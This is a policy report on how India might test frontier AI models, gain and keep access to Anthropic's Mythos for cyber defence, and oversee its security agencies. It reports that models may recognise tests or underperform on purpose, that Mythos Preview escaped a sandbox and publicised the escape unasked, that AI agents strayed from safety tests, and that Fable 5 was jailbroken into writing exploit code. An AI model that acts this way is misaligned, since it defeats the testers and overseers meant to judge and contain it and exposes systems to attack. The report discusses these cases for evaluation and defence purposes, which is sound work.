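Other conditions probably made the test harder. Zero Energy was small and tidy, with no real users to make mistakes and none of the forgotten old systems that most organisations have. The institute noted that better supporting tools, a larger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

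The result therefore shows that two models could take over a carefully built network without human help when nobody was defending it, not that anyone can now take over any company for $168. That should worry a small Indian utility with no security staff on duty at night, because its network would be undefended in much the same way. It is less alarming for a large bank with a good security team, although the test did not measure how much difference such a team would make.

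The setup error got through even though a specialist company and a national cyber agency had both helped with the range. Indian testers will make similar errors and should publish them, as the British institute did, so that officials know how much to rely on a result.

### Why a reassuring result can mislead

A model can fail a test of dangerous abilities by chance, and officials might then wrongly treat it as safe. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier and easier AISI range, which simulated a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who made only three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing it fail every time. Even ten failures in a row are weak evidence, since a model with a 10% success rate will produce them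 35% of the time. That rate could still be enough for an attacker who can make a hundred attempts.

The model may also improve without changing its name. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had managed. An Indian official who had cleared the older version would have been relying on an outdated result.

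Better tools can also make a model more capable without changing the model itself. A language model on its own produces text, but programmers can give it software that lets it run code, keep notes, check its work and split a job among several copies of itself. Each addition may let it finish tasks it used to fail. Testers can only try the tools that exist at the time, while the public may keep using the model for a year afterwards. A test report should therefore state the tools used, the spending limit and the number of attempts, and officials should be able to reopen a review if better tools appear.

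A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is known as test awareness. For well over a year, developers and outside testers have seen models write in their reasoning that a task looks artificial. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently with a real customer. It could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills, perhaps because its training has given it reasons to appear harmless. There is less evidence of deliberate underperformance than of test awareness, but a government relying on test scores has to consider the possibility.

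No method fully solves the problem of models recognising tests, but testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work, for example by using a real office's messy files with the names changed. They can tell the model in some runs that it is being tested and in others that it is not, then compare its behaviour. They can also read its reasoning for signs of suspicion, although a model may notice a test without writing that down. Retraining the model to do its best on the task is probably the strongest check on hidden abilities, but it needs the deepest access. Test awareness is therefore another reason for India to ask for access beyond the public interface.

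A model's awareness that it is being tested casts much less doubt on a finding that it has a dangerous ability than on a finding that it doesn't. A model that takes over a test network has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the network was real. So officials can usually put more trust in a test that finds a dangerous ability than in one that does not, as long as they check for errors that made the task too easy.

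Finally, two competent tests of the same model can lead to different conclusions. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks that included finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". AISI found that GPT-6 Astra got through a well-hardened network in every completed run. The two results are compatible because the tasks were different, but a regulator that saw only Irregular's result might have expected such a network to withstand the model.

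### Building a full laboratory

India could build an institute on the British model that tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and designs its own cyber ranges. India would then not have to rely on foreign governments to find out what a model can do, and it could judge whether a developer's own tests were any good. The experience would also help Indian agencies defend their networks.

The UK institute's budget of about $80 million a year is roughly ₹800 crore, or nearly 8% of what the Indian government approved for the entire IndiaAI Mission. India can afford this, and some salaries would be lower there, though probably not those of the few researchers who could work anywhere. Time is the bigger difficulty, because a new institute would need a few years to hire people, build tests and earn developers' trust. It would also have no guarantee of access to unreleased models, and without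 that access it could examine only published ones.

### Joining tests run by others

International cooperation could start sooner. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, more than 20 countries affirmed the role of safety institutes in international cooperation on AI risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw India's participation in the ministerial statement as a sign of political interest in an Indian institute.

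The UK looks like the most useful partner, because it publishes some of its methods and still gets models early. In September, the White House reportedly asked that American officials test new models first. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, nevertheless said on 12 October that his country had secured access to the latest generation of models for safety testing (Webindia123, *Build machines that serve us*, 2026). The UK had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests that the access was real, though brief.

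Developers are unlikely to let the British institute pass an unreleased model on to India. A more modest arrangement might work, in which Indian researchers write tests and British staff run them on the model during their own period of access, sending back only the scores. India would get early warning of problems such as a safeguard that fails in Bengali, and the model would run only where the developer had already agreed to it. The developer would still have to consent to the tests, but the request is small. India would have to change the questions regularly so that developers could not train on them.

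Secondments would also help, because a few Indian engineers who spent a year building ranges in London would bring home knowledge that is hard to get from published reports. The main risk is that India relies on cooperation instead of developing its own expertise. If nobody in Delhi can tell a good test from a bad one, India will have to accept its partners' conclusions.

### Specialising in what others neglect

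India could instead concentrate on what foreign tests leave out, starting with its own languages. A model's safeguards may work in English but fail in Hindi typed in Roman letters, or in the mix of Hindi and English that many people in Indian cities use. Testing for these failures depends more on native speakers than on expensive equipment.

If testers put 1,000 requests to a model in each of India's 22 constitutionally recognised languages, and a speaker of the language took two minutes to judge each answer, the judging would take about 33 hours per language. That is roughly one working week for each of 22 people. Translating the requests well would take longer, but testers could reuse most of them. The hub-and-spoke design helps here because universities spread across the country are well placed to do this work.

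The other neglected area is India's public digital systems, such as the Aadhaar identity scheme and the UPI payments network, which hundreds of millions of people rely on. Foreign institutes are unlikely to build a simulated UPI to test whether an AI agent can defraud its users, or to check whether a chatbot gives a widow correct advice about a pension that depends on her Aadhaar number. India could also build a cyber range that simulates a state electricity board's systems, including the old equipment that Zero Energy left out. The results would help the agencies that run these systems and perhaps other developing countries with similar ones.

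Specialisation would leave India dependent on developers and foreign governments to learn whether a new model is dangerous enough at hacking or biology to need a full review. The best plan is probably to start with languages and public systems, where India can be better than anyone else within a year or so, and to build a small central team for cyber testing at the same time. That team could practise on open-weight models and learn to check foreign reports. If it did well, the government could expand it into a full laboratory, and developers would have some evidence that India could handle their models competently.

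### The New Delhi Frontier Commitments

India has already persuaded developers to make commitments on AI usage and on "multilingual and contextual evaluations", the area where it has most to contribute. Vaishnaw announced these New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). The signatories are leading frontier companies and Indian developers, including Sarvam and Soket, as Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reported.

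Fortune (2026) reported that, under the commitment on usage, companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems. MeitY hopes this will help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The information could also help testers decide where to begin. If many people were found to ask for medical advice in Telugu, for example, it would be sensible to look for failures there.

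The commitment on evaluation is to strengthen the testing of AI systems across languages and local contexts. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) called it a clear requirement, the first of its kind, and credited years of research and advocacy, but noted that it is not binding. A signatory could run a short test in Hindi and keep the results private without breaking any law. The companies also did not agree to give the Indian government access to a model before launch, so the commitment at best improves their own testing.

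The main question now is whether the signatories have tested their models in Indian languages since February, and what they found. Voice of India, launched six months after the summit, is the kind of work the commitment calls for, but it came from a university research group and a company that was not among the Indian signatories Vaishnaw named, so it does not show that the frontier companies have kept their promise. MeitY could ask each signatory which Indian languages it has tested, on how many questions and with what scores. A company that has done the work could answer within days, and the Safety Institute could check a sample of the answers through the public interface without needing a new law or anyone's permission.

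## Government access for cyber defence and national security

Testing a model shows Indian officials what other people might do with it. Indian agencies also want to use the strongest models themselves, mainly to find flaws in the country's software before attackers do. It took them about seven months to get lasting access to Mythos, and press reports from that period contradict each other.

### How India got access to Mythos

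Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview had found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, according to Goswami, Das and Sharma's *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). Engineers without security training had used the model to produce a working attack overnight. Project Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners were all American. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, said MeitY was talking to the US government, Anthropic and companies testing the model, Outlook Business reported in *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns*.

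In May, India was mostly using a weaker model to prepare its systems for attackers who might have Mythos, though some reports made it sound as if India already had Mythos itself. Business Today (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote on 27 May that the Indian government and technology firms had joined forces to test Mythos. CERT-In was checking Aadhaar and government login systems for weaknesses. But the same article noted that many companies had no direct access to Mythos and were using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. Officials were still negotiating with the US over a secure setup.

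On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was giving about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries, access to its Mythos model. It declined to name them, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times quoted an unnamed person as saying that India was on the list, according to a TechCrunch article excerpted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. On 6 June unnamed sources told the news agency PTI that a single-digit number of government agencies and private firms in India had secured access, but did not name them (Rediff, *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity*, 2026).

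The government gave a quite different account in July. Krishnan said on 3 July that India was talking to American officials to get access to Project Glasswing, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). On 13 July he said the process was still under negotiation and that US export restrictions were a hurdle.

The best explanation comes from *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (Aryan, 2026), which reported that Indian agencies briefly used Anthropic's latest models before US restrictions halted foreign access. If so, the June reports were right when they appeared, and by July officials were trying to regain the access the US had cut off. Some agencies may also have been on the access list in June without having used the model, because Anthropic required each new organisation to meet its security requirements first, according to its announcement, *Expanding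 Project Glasswing* (2026).

On 3 November, IT ministry sources said that CERT-In had gained access to Mythos and would start experimenting with it. They expected the process to be slow, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). The sources did not say which version CERT-In had, what it would cost or whether the US government had approved the arrangement.

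CERT-In is the only Indian organisation that officials have described as having access, and those officials were unnamed. SuperKalam's *Key cybersecurity agencies set to get access to Anthropic's Mythos*, a summary of a press report for exam candidates, listed three more government bodies.

| Organisation | What sources reported | Access confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-In | Had access by early November | By unnamed ministry sources |
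| NCIIPC | Set to get access in June | No |
| Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre (I4C), under the home ministry | Set to get access in June | No |
| Digital Intelligence Platform, the telecom department's system for sharing data on fraud | Set to get access in June | No |
| Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services | Likely to get access, as of late May | No |
| The Indian organisations in the June expansion | Fewer than ten, government and private | By unnamed sources, without names |

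India's National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) protects power grids and banks, so giving it access to powerful AI models would probably do more for public safety than giving access to another software company.

### CERT-In's sandbox and the 60–70% figure

While it waited, CERT-In set up a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, which officials also called a "war room". Its staff used other AI models there to find and fix flaws in code. Krishnan called this a "dry run" for Mythos, according to another IANS report, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).

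News reports differ on what officials' estimate of the other models' abilities measured. A 3 July report said existing models could carry out around 60–70% of the testing exercise. A report ten days later described the estimate as the share of Mythos' capabilities that those models offered. Neither report explains how it was measured.

How much safer a system becomes depends on which flaws are found, as well as how many. Suppose a payments system has 100 flaws and CERT-In finds 65 of them with an ordinary model. If the other 35 include the flaws that an attacker with Mythos would use, the system is hardly safer from that attacker. If the 35 are obscure and harmless, the ordinary model has found nearly all the flaws that matter.

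Security experts also disagree about how far ahead Mythos is. Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) rejects the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and blames uncritical press coverage. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offers evidence for a large gap. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two versions contain different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. But together with the results from AISI's cyber ranges, it makes Schneier's view hard to accept in full.

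CERT-In can now test how much better Mythos is than a cheaper model at finding software flaws. It could run both on the same government code, with the same budget, and compare the serious flaws that its analysts confirm. If the cheaper model did nearly as well, India could worry much less about losing Mythos again.

### From a suspected flaw to a repaired one

Finding flaws with an AI model takes five steps:

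1. The agency chooses some source code or a copy of a working system, and gets the owner's permission. Source code lets the model read the program directly, while a working copy shows whether an attack would succeed.
2. Engineers put the copy on machines that cannot reach the live system, and run the model. Several instances of the model can search different parts of the code and write up what they find.
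3. An analyst reproduces each suspected flaw, and checks whether an attacker could reach it, how much damage it could do and whether somebody has already reported it.
4. The agency privately tells whoever maintains the software, with enough detail for them to reproduce the flaw.
5. The maintainer writes and tests a patch, and every organisation that uses the software installs it.

The isolation in the second step protects other systems from the model. In one test, a simulated user told Mythos Preview to escape its sandbox and find a way to message a researcher. The model did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its escape on public websites. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released in November, showed a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests. The model still needs a sealed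 environment when it is attacking a copy of a national identity system. If Mythos runs on the provider's computers, CERT-In cannot seal the environment completely, because the test machines need a connection to those computers. Engineers should block every other connection.

The work slows down sharply after the second step. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws that Mythos and other Claude models have found in open-source software:

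| Stage | Number of flaws on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the suspected flaws. Anthropic calls human review the limiting step and has sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without it. Maintainers had patched about one in eight reported flaws. Some had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

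The backlog is growing. Anthropic's total of patched flaws was 421 in early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Over the next eight weeks, the models found 11,813 more suspected flaws while the number patched rose by 208, or about one patch for every 57 new findings.

Patrick Garrity, who tracks the project for the security company VulnCheck, thinks the results are even weaker. Anthropic's detailed ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed on 2 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The higher figure of 629 is probably closer to the truth, because Anthropic rarely updates the ledger and Garrity himself found 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to the company. His evidence on quality is more worrying for India. The maintainers of curl, a program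 that a great many devices use to transfer data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. An agency that trusted the model's ratings would assign its few engineers to the wrong flaws.

Indian departments could do better than these figures suggest, because a department that controls its own code can fix it without relying on open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers. In May Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own software. But contractors wrote many government systems, and a department may no longer have staff who understand the code or a contract that requires the supplier to repair it.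 Repair deadlines in new contracts would help more than a second Mythos account.

A simple example shows why CERT-In is right to start slowly. Suppose one scan produces 1,000 suspected flaws, and each analyst can check four a day. Ten analysts would need five weeks to check them all. If 940 proved real and departments repaired 100 a month, repairs would take more than nine months. Until then, CERT-In would hold a list of unrepaired flaws in government systems, which would be a target for spies. It should scan only as much code as departments can repair, starting with the systems whose failure would do the most harm.

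Attackers can skip most of these steps because they need only one working flaw and don't have to report it, repair it or avoid breaking anything. In an April advisory quoted by Goswami and colleagues, CERT-In told organisations to assume that attackers could exploit a newly disclosed critical flaw "within hours, not weeks". Yet serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Publishing a patch also reveals to attackers where the flaw was, so the danger can rise for anyone slow to install it.

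Indian agencies that run the affected open-source software may soon have even less time to get a patch and install it. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to disclose high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days instead of its usual 90, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

Known flaws and undetected breaches may be more urgent problems than new flaws. On 15 October CERT-In warned about AI agents that had strayed out of companies' safety tests and others that criminals were running. Both kinds had exploited old, well-known gaps, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026). Most of the targeted companies did not know their networks had been breached, Business Standard reported in *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026). A department that hasn't installed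 last year's patches, or cannot detect a break-in, should fix that before it looks for unknown flaws.

### What a foreign provider could learn

When a CERT-In analyst asks a hosted model to examine code, the code goes to computers that the provider or its cloud supplier controls. The provider could see the code, any passwords or personal records left in it, and the flaws that the model finds, which are probably the most sensitive part. The provider could also learn from the pattern of requests, since a sudden run of questions about one make of router suggests that the Indian government relies on it or has found an intruder in it.

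Anthropic's agreement with CERT-In, which neither side has published, would determine how much data the company stores, for how long and who can read it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep some records, because it needs to detect misuse of a model this dangerous. India therefore probably cannot expect a promise that nobody will ever look at its queries.

The US government could also obtain some of this information. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, a provider that receives a valid legal order must hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Developers also share some information voluntarily. OpenAI gave US officials the names of GPT-5.6's first customers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses their models had found. This does not show that the US government reads Indian queries, but India would be unlikely to find out if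 it did.

The Free Press Journal's summary of its November article describes CERT-In as using limited datasets in an isolated environment. The article, a PTI report, mentions neither precaution, so it is unclear how firmly officials have committed to them. Both would be sensible. Isolation stops the model from damaging a live system but does little to hide what an analyst sends to the provider. Limiting the datasets would reduce that exposure.

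Limiting the data does more to protect secrecy. CERT-In can replace citizens' records with invented ones, remove passwords and agency names, and send one part of a program at a time. However, Mythos is unusually good at combining several minor flaws into a serious attack, and it will miss combinations that span different parts of the program if it never receives those parts together.

If local hosting meant that Anthropic ran Mythos in an Indian data centre, the data would stay in the country, but the company would still control the model and an American order could still reach it. If it meant that CERT-In ran the model on its own machines, Anthropic might not see how it was used, but would have to give a foreign government the parameters of one of its most dangerous models, or lock them inside special hardware that CERT-In could use but not open. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities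 Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) links to an earlier report that the Indian government was seeking such "sovereign hosting". Officials have not announced that they got it.

India could also divide the work by sensitivity. Mythos could examine open-source programs, whose code is already public, though the flaws it finds would still need to be kept confidential. Analysts could use it on government code after removing the data. For the few systems whose design is secret, CERT-In could run an open-weight model on its own disconnected machines, but it would find fewer flaws.

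### Intelligence, policing and military use

The reports about Mythos in India describe finding and repairing flaws, and none describes spying, police investigations or military operations. A model that can find a flaw in an Indian server can also find one in a foreign server, so whether it is used only for defence depends on which agency has the account and what its rules allow.

India divides responsibility for cybersecurity between ministries. CERT-In is under MeitY, I4C is under the home ministry and the Defence Cyber Agency is under the defence ministry (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In September 2024, the government clarified the division by making the home ministry responsible for cybercrime and the National Security Council Secretariat, which serves the prime minister, responsible for overall coordination.

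Giving NCIIPC access to Mythos could create a conflict of interest, because it is responsible for protecting essential systems but belongs to the National Technical Research Organisation (NTRO), an intelligence agency. Intelligence officers may want to keep a newly found flaw secret so that they can use it against a foreign target, even if Indian hospitals run the same software. The US and British governments have published their procedures for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, but India has no published equivalent. If NCIIPC gets access, the government should decide in advance who will make that decision, and the default should be to get the flaw fixed.

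More is known about how Indian police use AI, although not about their use of frontier models. Police forces use facial recognition, and Delhi Police disclosed in 2022 that it treated any match above 80% similarity as positive. The system could easily identify the wrong person at that threshold, because many people look fairly alike to a camera. I4C works on cybercrime and could use a model like Mythos to examine malicious software, but it would be investigating particular suspects, which carries different risks from fixing a government website.

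The defence ministry presented 75 AI products in July 2022. In October 2024, the armed forces launched a framework for judging whether military AI systems are reliable, but the public doesn't know how strictly they apply it. The reported preference for Indian models in defence would in any case limit the military's use of American ones.

Intelligence agencies' use of AI is the area about which least is known. The government acknowledges NATGRID, a system that lets intelligence and police agencies search travel, banking and other databases. Language models would make these searches far more powerful, since an analyst could ask for everyone who fits a description and get a ranked list with reasons. The agencies disclose almost nothing about whether they already use language models this way.

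### The rules on the agencies themselves

Three gaps in Indian law leave outsiders with little control over how these agencies use AI.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the central government exempt any state body it names from the whole Act, on grounds such as state security and public order. A named agency would not have to tell people that it holds their data, correct errors in that data or report a leak to the Data Protection Board. A narrower exemption, for anyone processing data to prevent or investigate crime, removes most duties but still requires reasonable security precautions. Under the timetable the government set in November 2025, most of the Act's duties begin only in May 2027.

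This matters less for finding software flaws, because most source code contains no personal data. It matters a great deal if CERT-In tests a system with real Aadhaar records, or if a police force uses a model to pick out suspects.

The second gap is in public access to information. In November 2023 the government added CERT-In to the list of intelligence and security organisations exempt from the Right to Information Act of 2005, which lets citizens demand official records. NTRO and NATGRID are also on the list. Except in cases of alleged corruption or human rights violations, CERT-In can refuse to disclose how many flaws Mythos has found, how many departments have fixed, or what Anthropic may keep. Any information CERT-In passes to the government is also exempt.

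MeitY remains covered by the Act, so a citizen could ask the ministry for its correspondence or contract with Anthropic. The ministry could refuse on grounds of security or commercial confidence, although the Act allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm. An application under the same Act led the Delhi Police to release its threshold figure, and critics could then object to it.

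No dedicated statute governs India's main intelligence agencies. CERT-In and the agency that protects critical infrastructure have a basis in the Information Technology Act, but governments created the Intelligence Bureau, the Research and Analysis Wing and NTRO by executive decision. Parliament has never defined their powers or set up a committee to supervise them, and a private member's bill to do so in 2011 did not pass. In 2018 the government's expert committee on data protection, led by the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna, warned that much intelligence gathering took place outside the law with little meaningful oversight.

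When an agency intercepts messages, a senior civil servant must approve the order and a committee of other civil servants reviews it. No judge takes part in either step. The rules govern the collection of messages much more than how an agency later uses them. An agency that has lawfully collected a million messages does not obviously need new approval to have an AI model read them all, even though no team of people could have done so.

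### How much secrecy the work needs

The agencies have good reasons to keep some of this work secret. Publishing an unrepaired flaw invites attacks, and even announcing that CERT-In is examining a particular payments system shows attackers where to look. Foreign spies would want to know what India's tools miss. CERT-In is also short of experts, and answering questions takes them away from repairs. A provider may refuse to give a restricted model to an agency that cannot keep details confidential.

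But most of these reasons weaken once a flaw has been repaired, and none justifies hiding how many flaws remain open. An agency that supervises itself has an incentive to announce the flaws it finds and stay quiet about those it fails to fix. It may also keep flaws secret to use them for spying, send more data abroad than it admitted, or let an account meant for defence be used for police work. Outsiders would probably learn of any of this only after a leak.

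Oversight improvised after a scandal has not worked well. In 2021 the Supreme Court examined allegations that the government had used Pegasus, an Israeli spyware tool, against journalists and politicians. The court held that the government could not avoid scrutiny merely by mentioning national security, and it appointed a technical committee. In 2022 the court disclosed that the committee had reported that the government did not cooperate. A standing overseer would need technical staff who could understand classified records, and a legal right to see them. It might be a retired judge with a few engineers, or a small parliamentary committee whose members have security clearance. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, so the overseer should read the records on the agency's premises.

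CERT-In could safely publish how many flaws it has confirmed, reported and seen repaired, and how long the repairs took. Only the overseer would need the details, including those of any flaw that an agency had decided to keep secret.

Anthropic already uses a technique that would make such totals harder to falsify. For each finding in its ledger, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recompute the code to check that the company has not altered them. If CERT-In did the same, an auditor could confirm months later when the agency recorded a flaw and how long it stayed open. The auditor would also need the logs of what the model found, because the hashes would not reveal flaws that CERT-In never recorded.

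The promised AI law would be a natural place for these duties. Aryan reported in July that the government was considering a unified command centre for AI-related cyber threats under MeitY, with legal authority from the new law. Goswami and colleagues prefer a small task force under the National Cyber Security Coordinator that could advise but not give orders, partly because it would build on existing agencies. A command centre could do more to reduce the repair backlog if it had the power to set deadlines for departments. That power is also a reason to write the oversight into the same law. Aryan reported that frontier AI companies would probably have representatives in the centre. Their engineers could be very useful when a model behaves strangely, but they should not see the list of open flaws or help choose which company's model the government buys.

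## Keeping access when another government can cut it off

CERT-In can use Mythos only as long as the US government lets Anthropic supply it. In June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, with almost no warning. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers, including Americans, for almost three weeks. Indian officials have been looking for ways to protect against a repeat ever since.

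### The June directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter directing it to suspend access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

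The cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

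Anthropic was judging its own product, and US officials disagreed with its assessment. One told Politico that they had turned to export controls only after spending hours begging Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Foreign users had no say in the decision and no time to prepare for it, which matters more for India than who was right.

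| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On sale to the public | With selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | US clears a list of trusted partners |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back on sale worldwide | Back for a set of US organisations; Anthropic still discussing foreign partners with officials |

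### How one letter could do this

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation would need (Lawfare). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

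The letter to Anthropic rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation covering items that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department used these grounds to demand a licence for foreigners of every nationality, which also blocked access for Indian hospitals.

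The weakest part of the legal argument is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. When someone in Pune sends a question to a server in Virginia, the answer crosses a border but the model stays in Virginia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests it may not have that power yet.

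Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply that a foreign rival could use a model's answers to train a copy. It compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet US rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why a model should be treated differently when copying either one is laborious.

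Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to rule on it. An Indian agency could not rely on a lawsuit to keep its access, because the model would be unavailable while the court considered the case.

### Partial restoration

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic described the organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios, which had seen the letter, reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

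The formal controls ended on 30 June, but foreign partners did not get Mythos 5 back that day. Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for the wider group of domestic and foreign Glasswing partners. Two weeks later, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* still listed US export restrictions as a key hurdle. Since Commerce had already lifted the controls, the obstacle was probably Anthropic's informal coordination with US officials. India would find that harder to deal with than a regulation because there is no published text to challenge or comply with.

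### What the American assurance is worth

India's first reaction was to look for ways to depend less on foreign AI. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that by 15 June the government had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend how to fill them. The government planned to use the recommendations to expand the IndiaAI Mission or start a new programme.

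Krishnan then raised the matter in Washington while attending a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries working on AI supply chains. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reported his remarks on 25 June. He said India needed to know how American AI could be a reliable source of technology, because "we can't have abrupt cut-offs". According to *US-India AI Talks* (2026), he said the Americans replied by explaining how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue".

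The headline of Seth (2026), *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*, calls this an assurance, but Krishnan himself spoke only of being given "an understanding" of the American position. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, promised only a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models and said the details were too sensitive to discuss publicly. Neither government has published a written commitment.

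An unwritten assurance still has some value. The United States wants India inside its technology network and away from China's, so breaking the promise would hurt it diplomatically. Indian officials also know whom to contact. But Helberg works for the State Department, and Commerce did not need State's agreement to send the June letter. Another major export rule came out under the BIS name in November, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. So India can't be sure which part of the US government would have to keep the promise.

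The phrase "trusted partners" is also undefined. In June it meant a list of American organisations that one official could edit. India's experience since then suggests the assurance means access will come eventually. CERT-In did not get access to Mythos until November, more than four months after Krishnan's talks.

The next cut-off could last longer. In June, American customers lost Fable 5 too, which gave both Anthropic and the government a strong reason to settle quickly. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company can exclude only foreigners next time, far fewer Americans will complain.

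### An agreement between governments

A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate and would probably take years. India would do better to ask for a published licence exception for named Indian agencies. The exception would bind BIS, the office that sends the letters, until BIS changed the rule. Anthropic's lawyers would also know exactly which agencies the company could keep serving.

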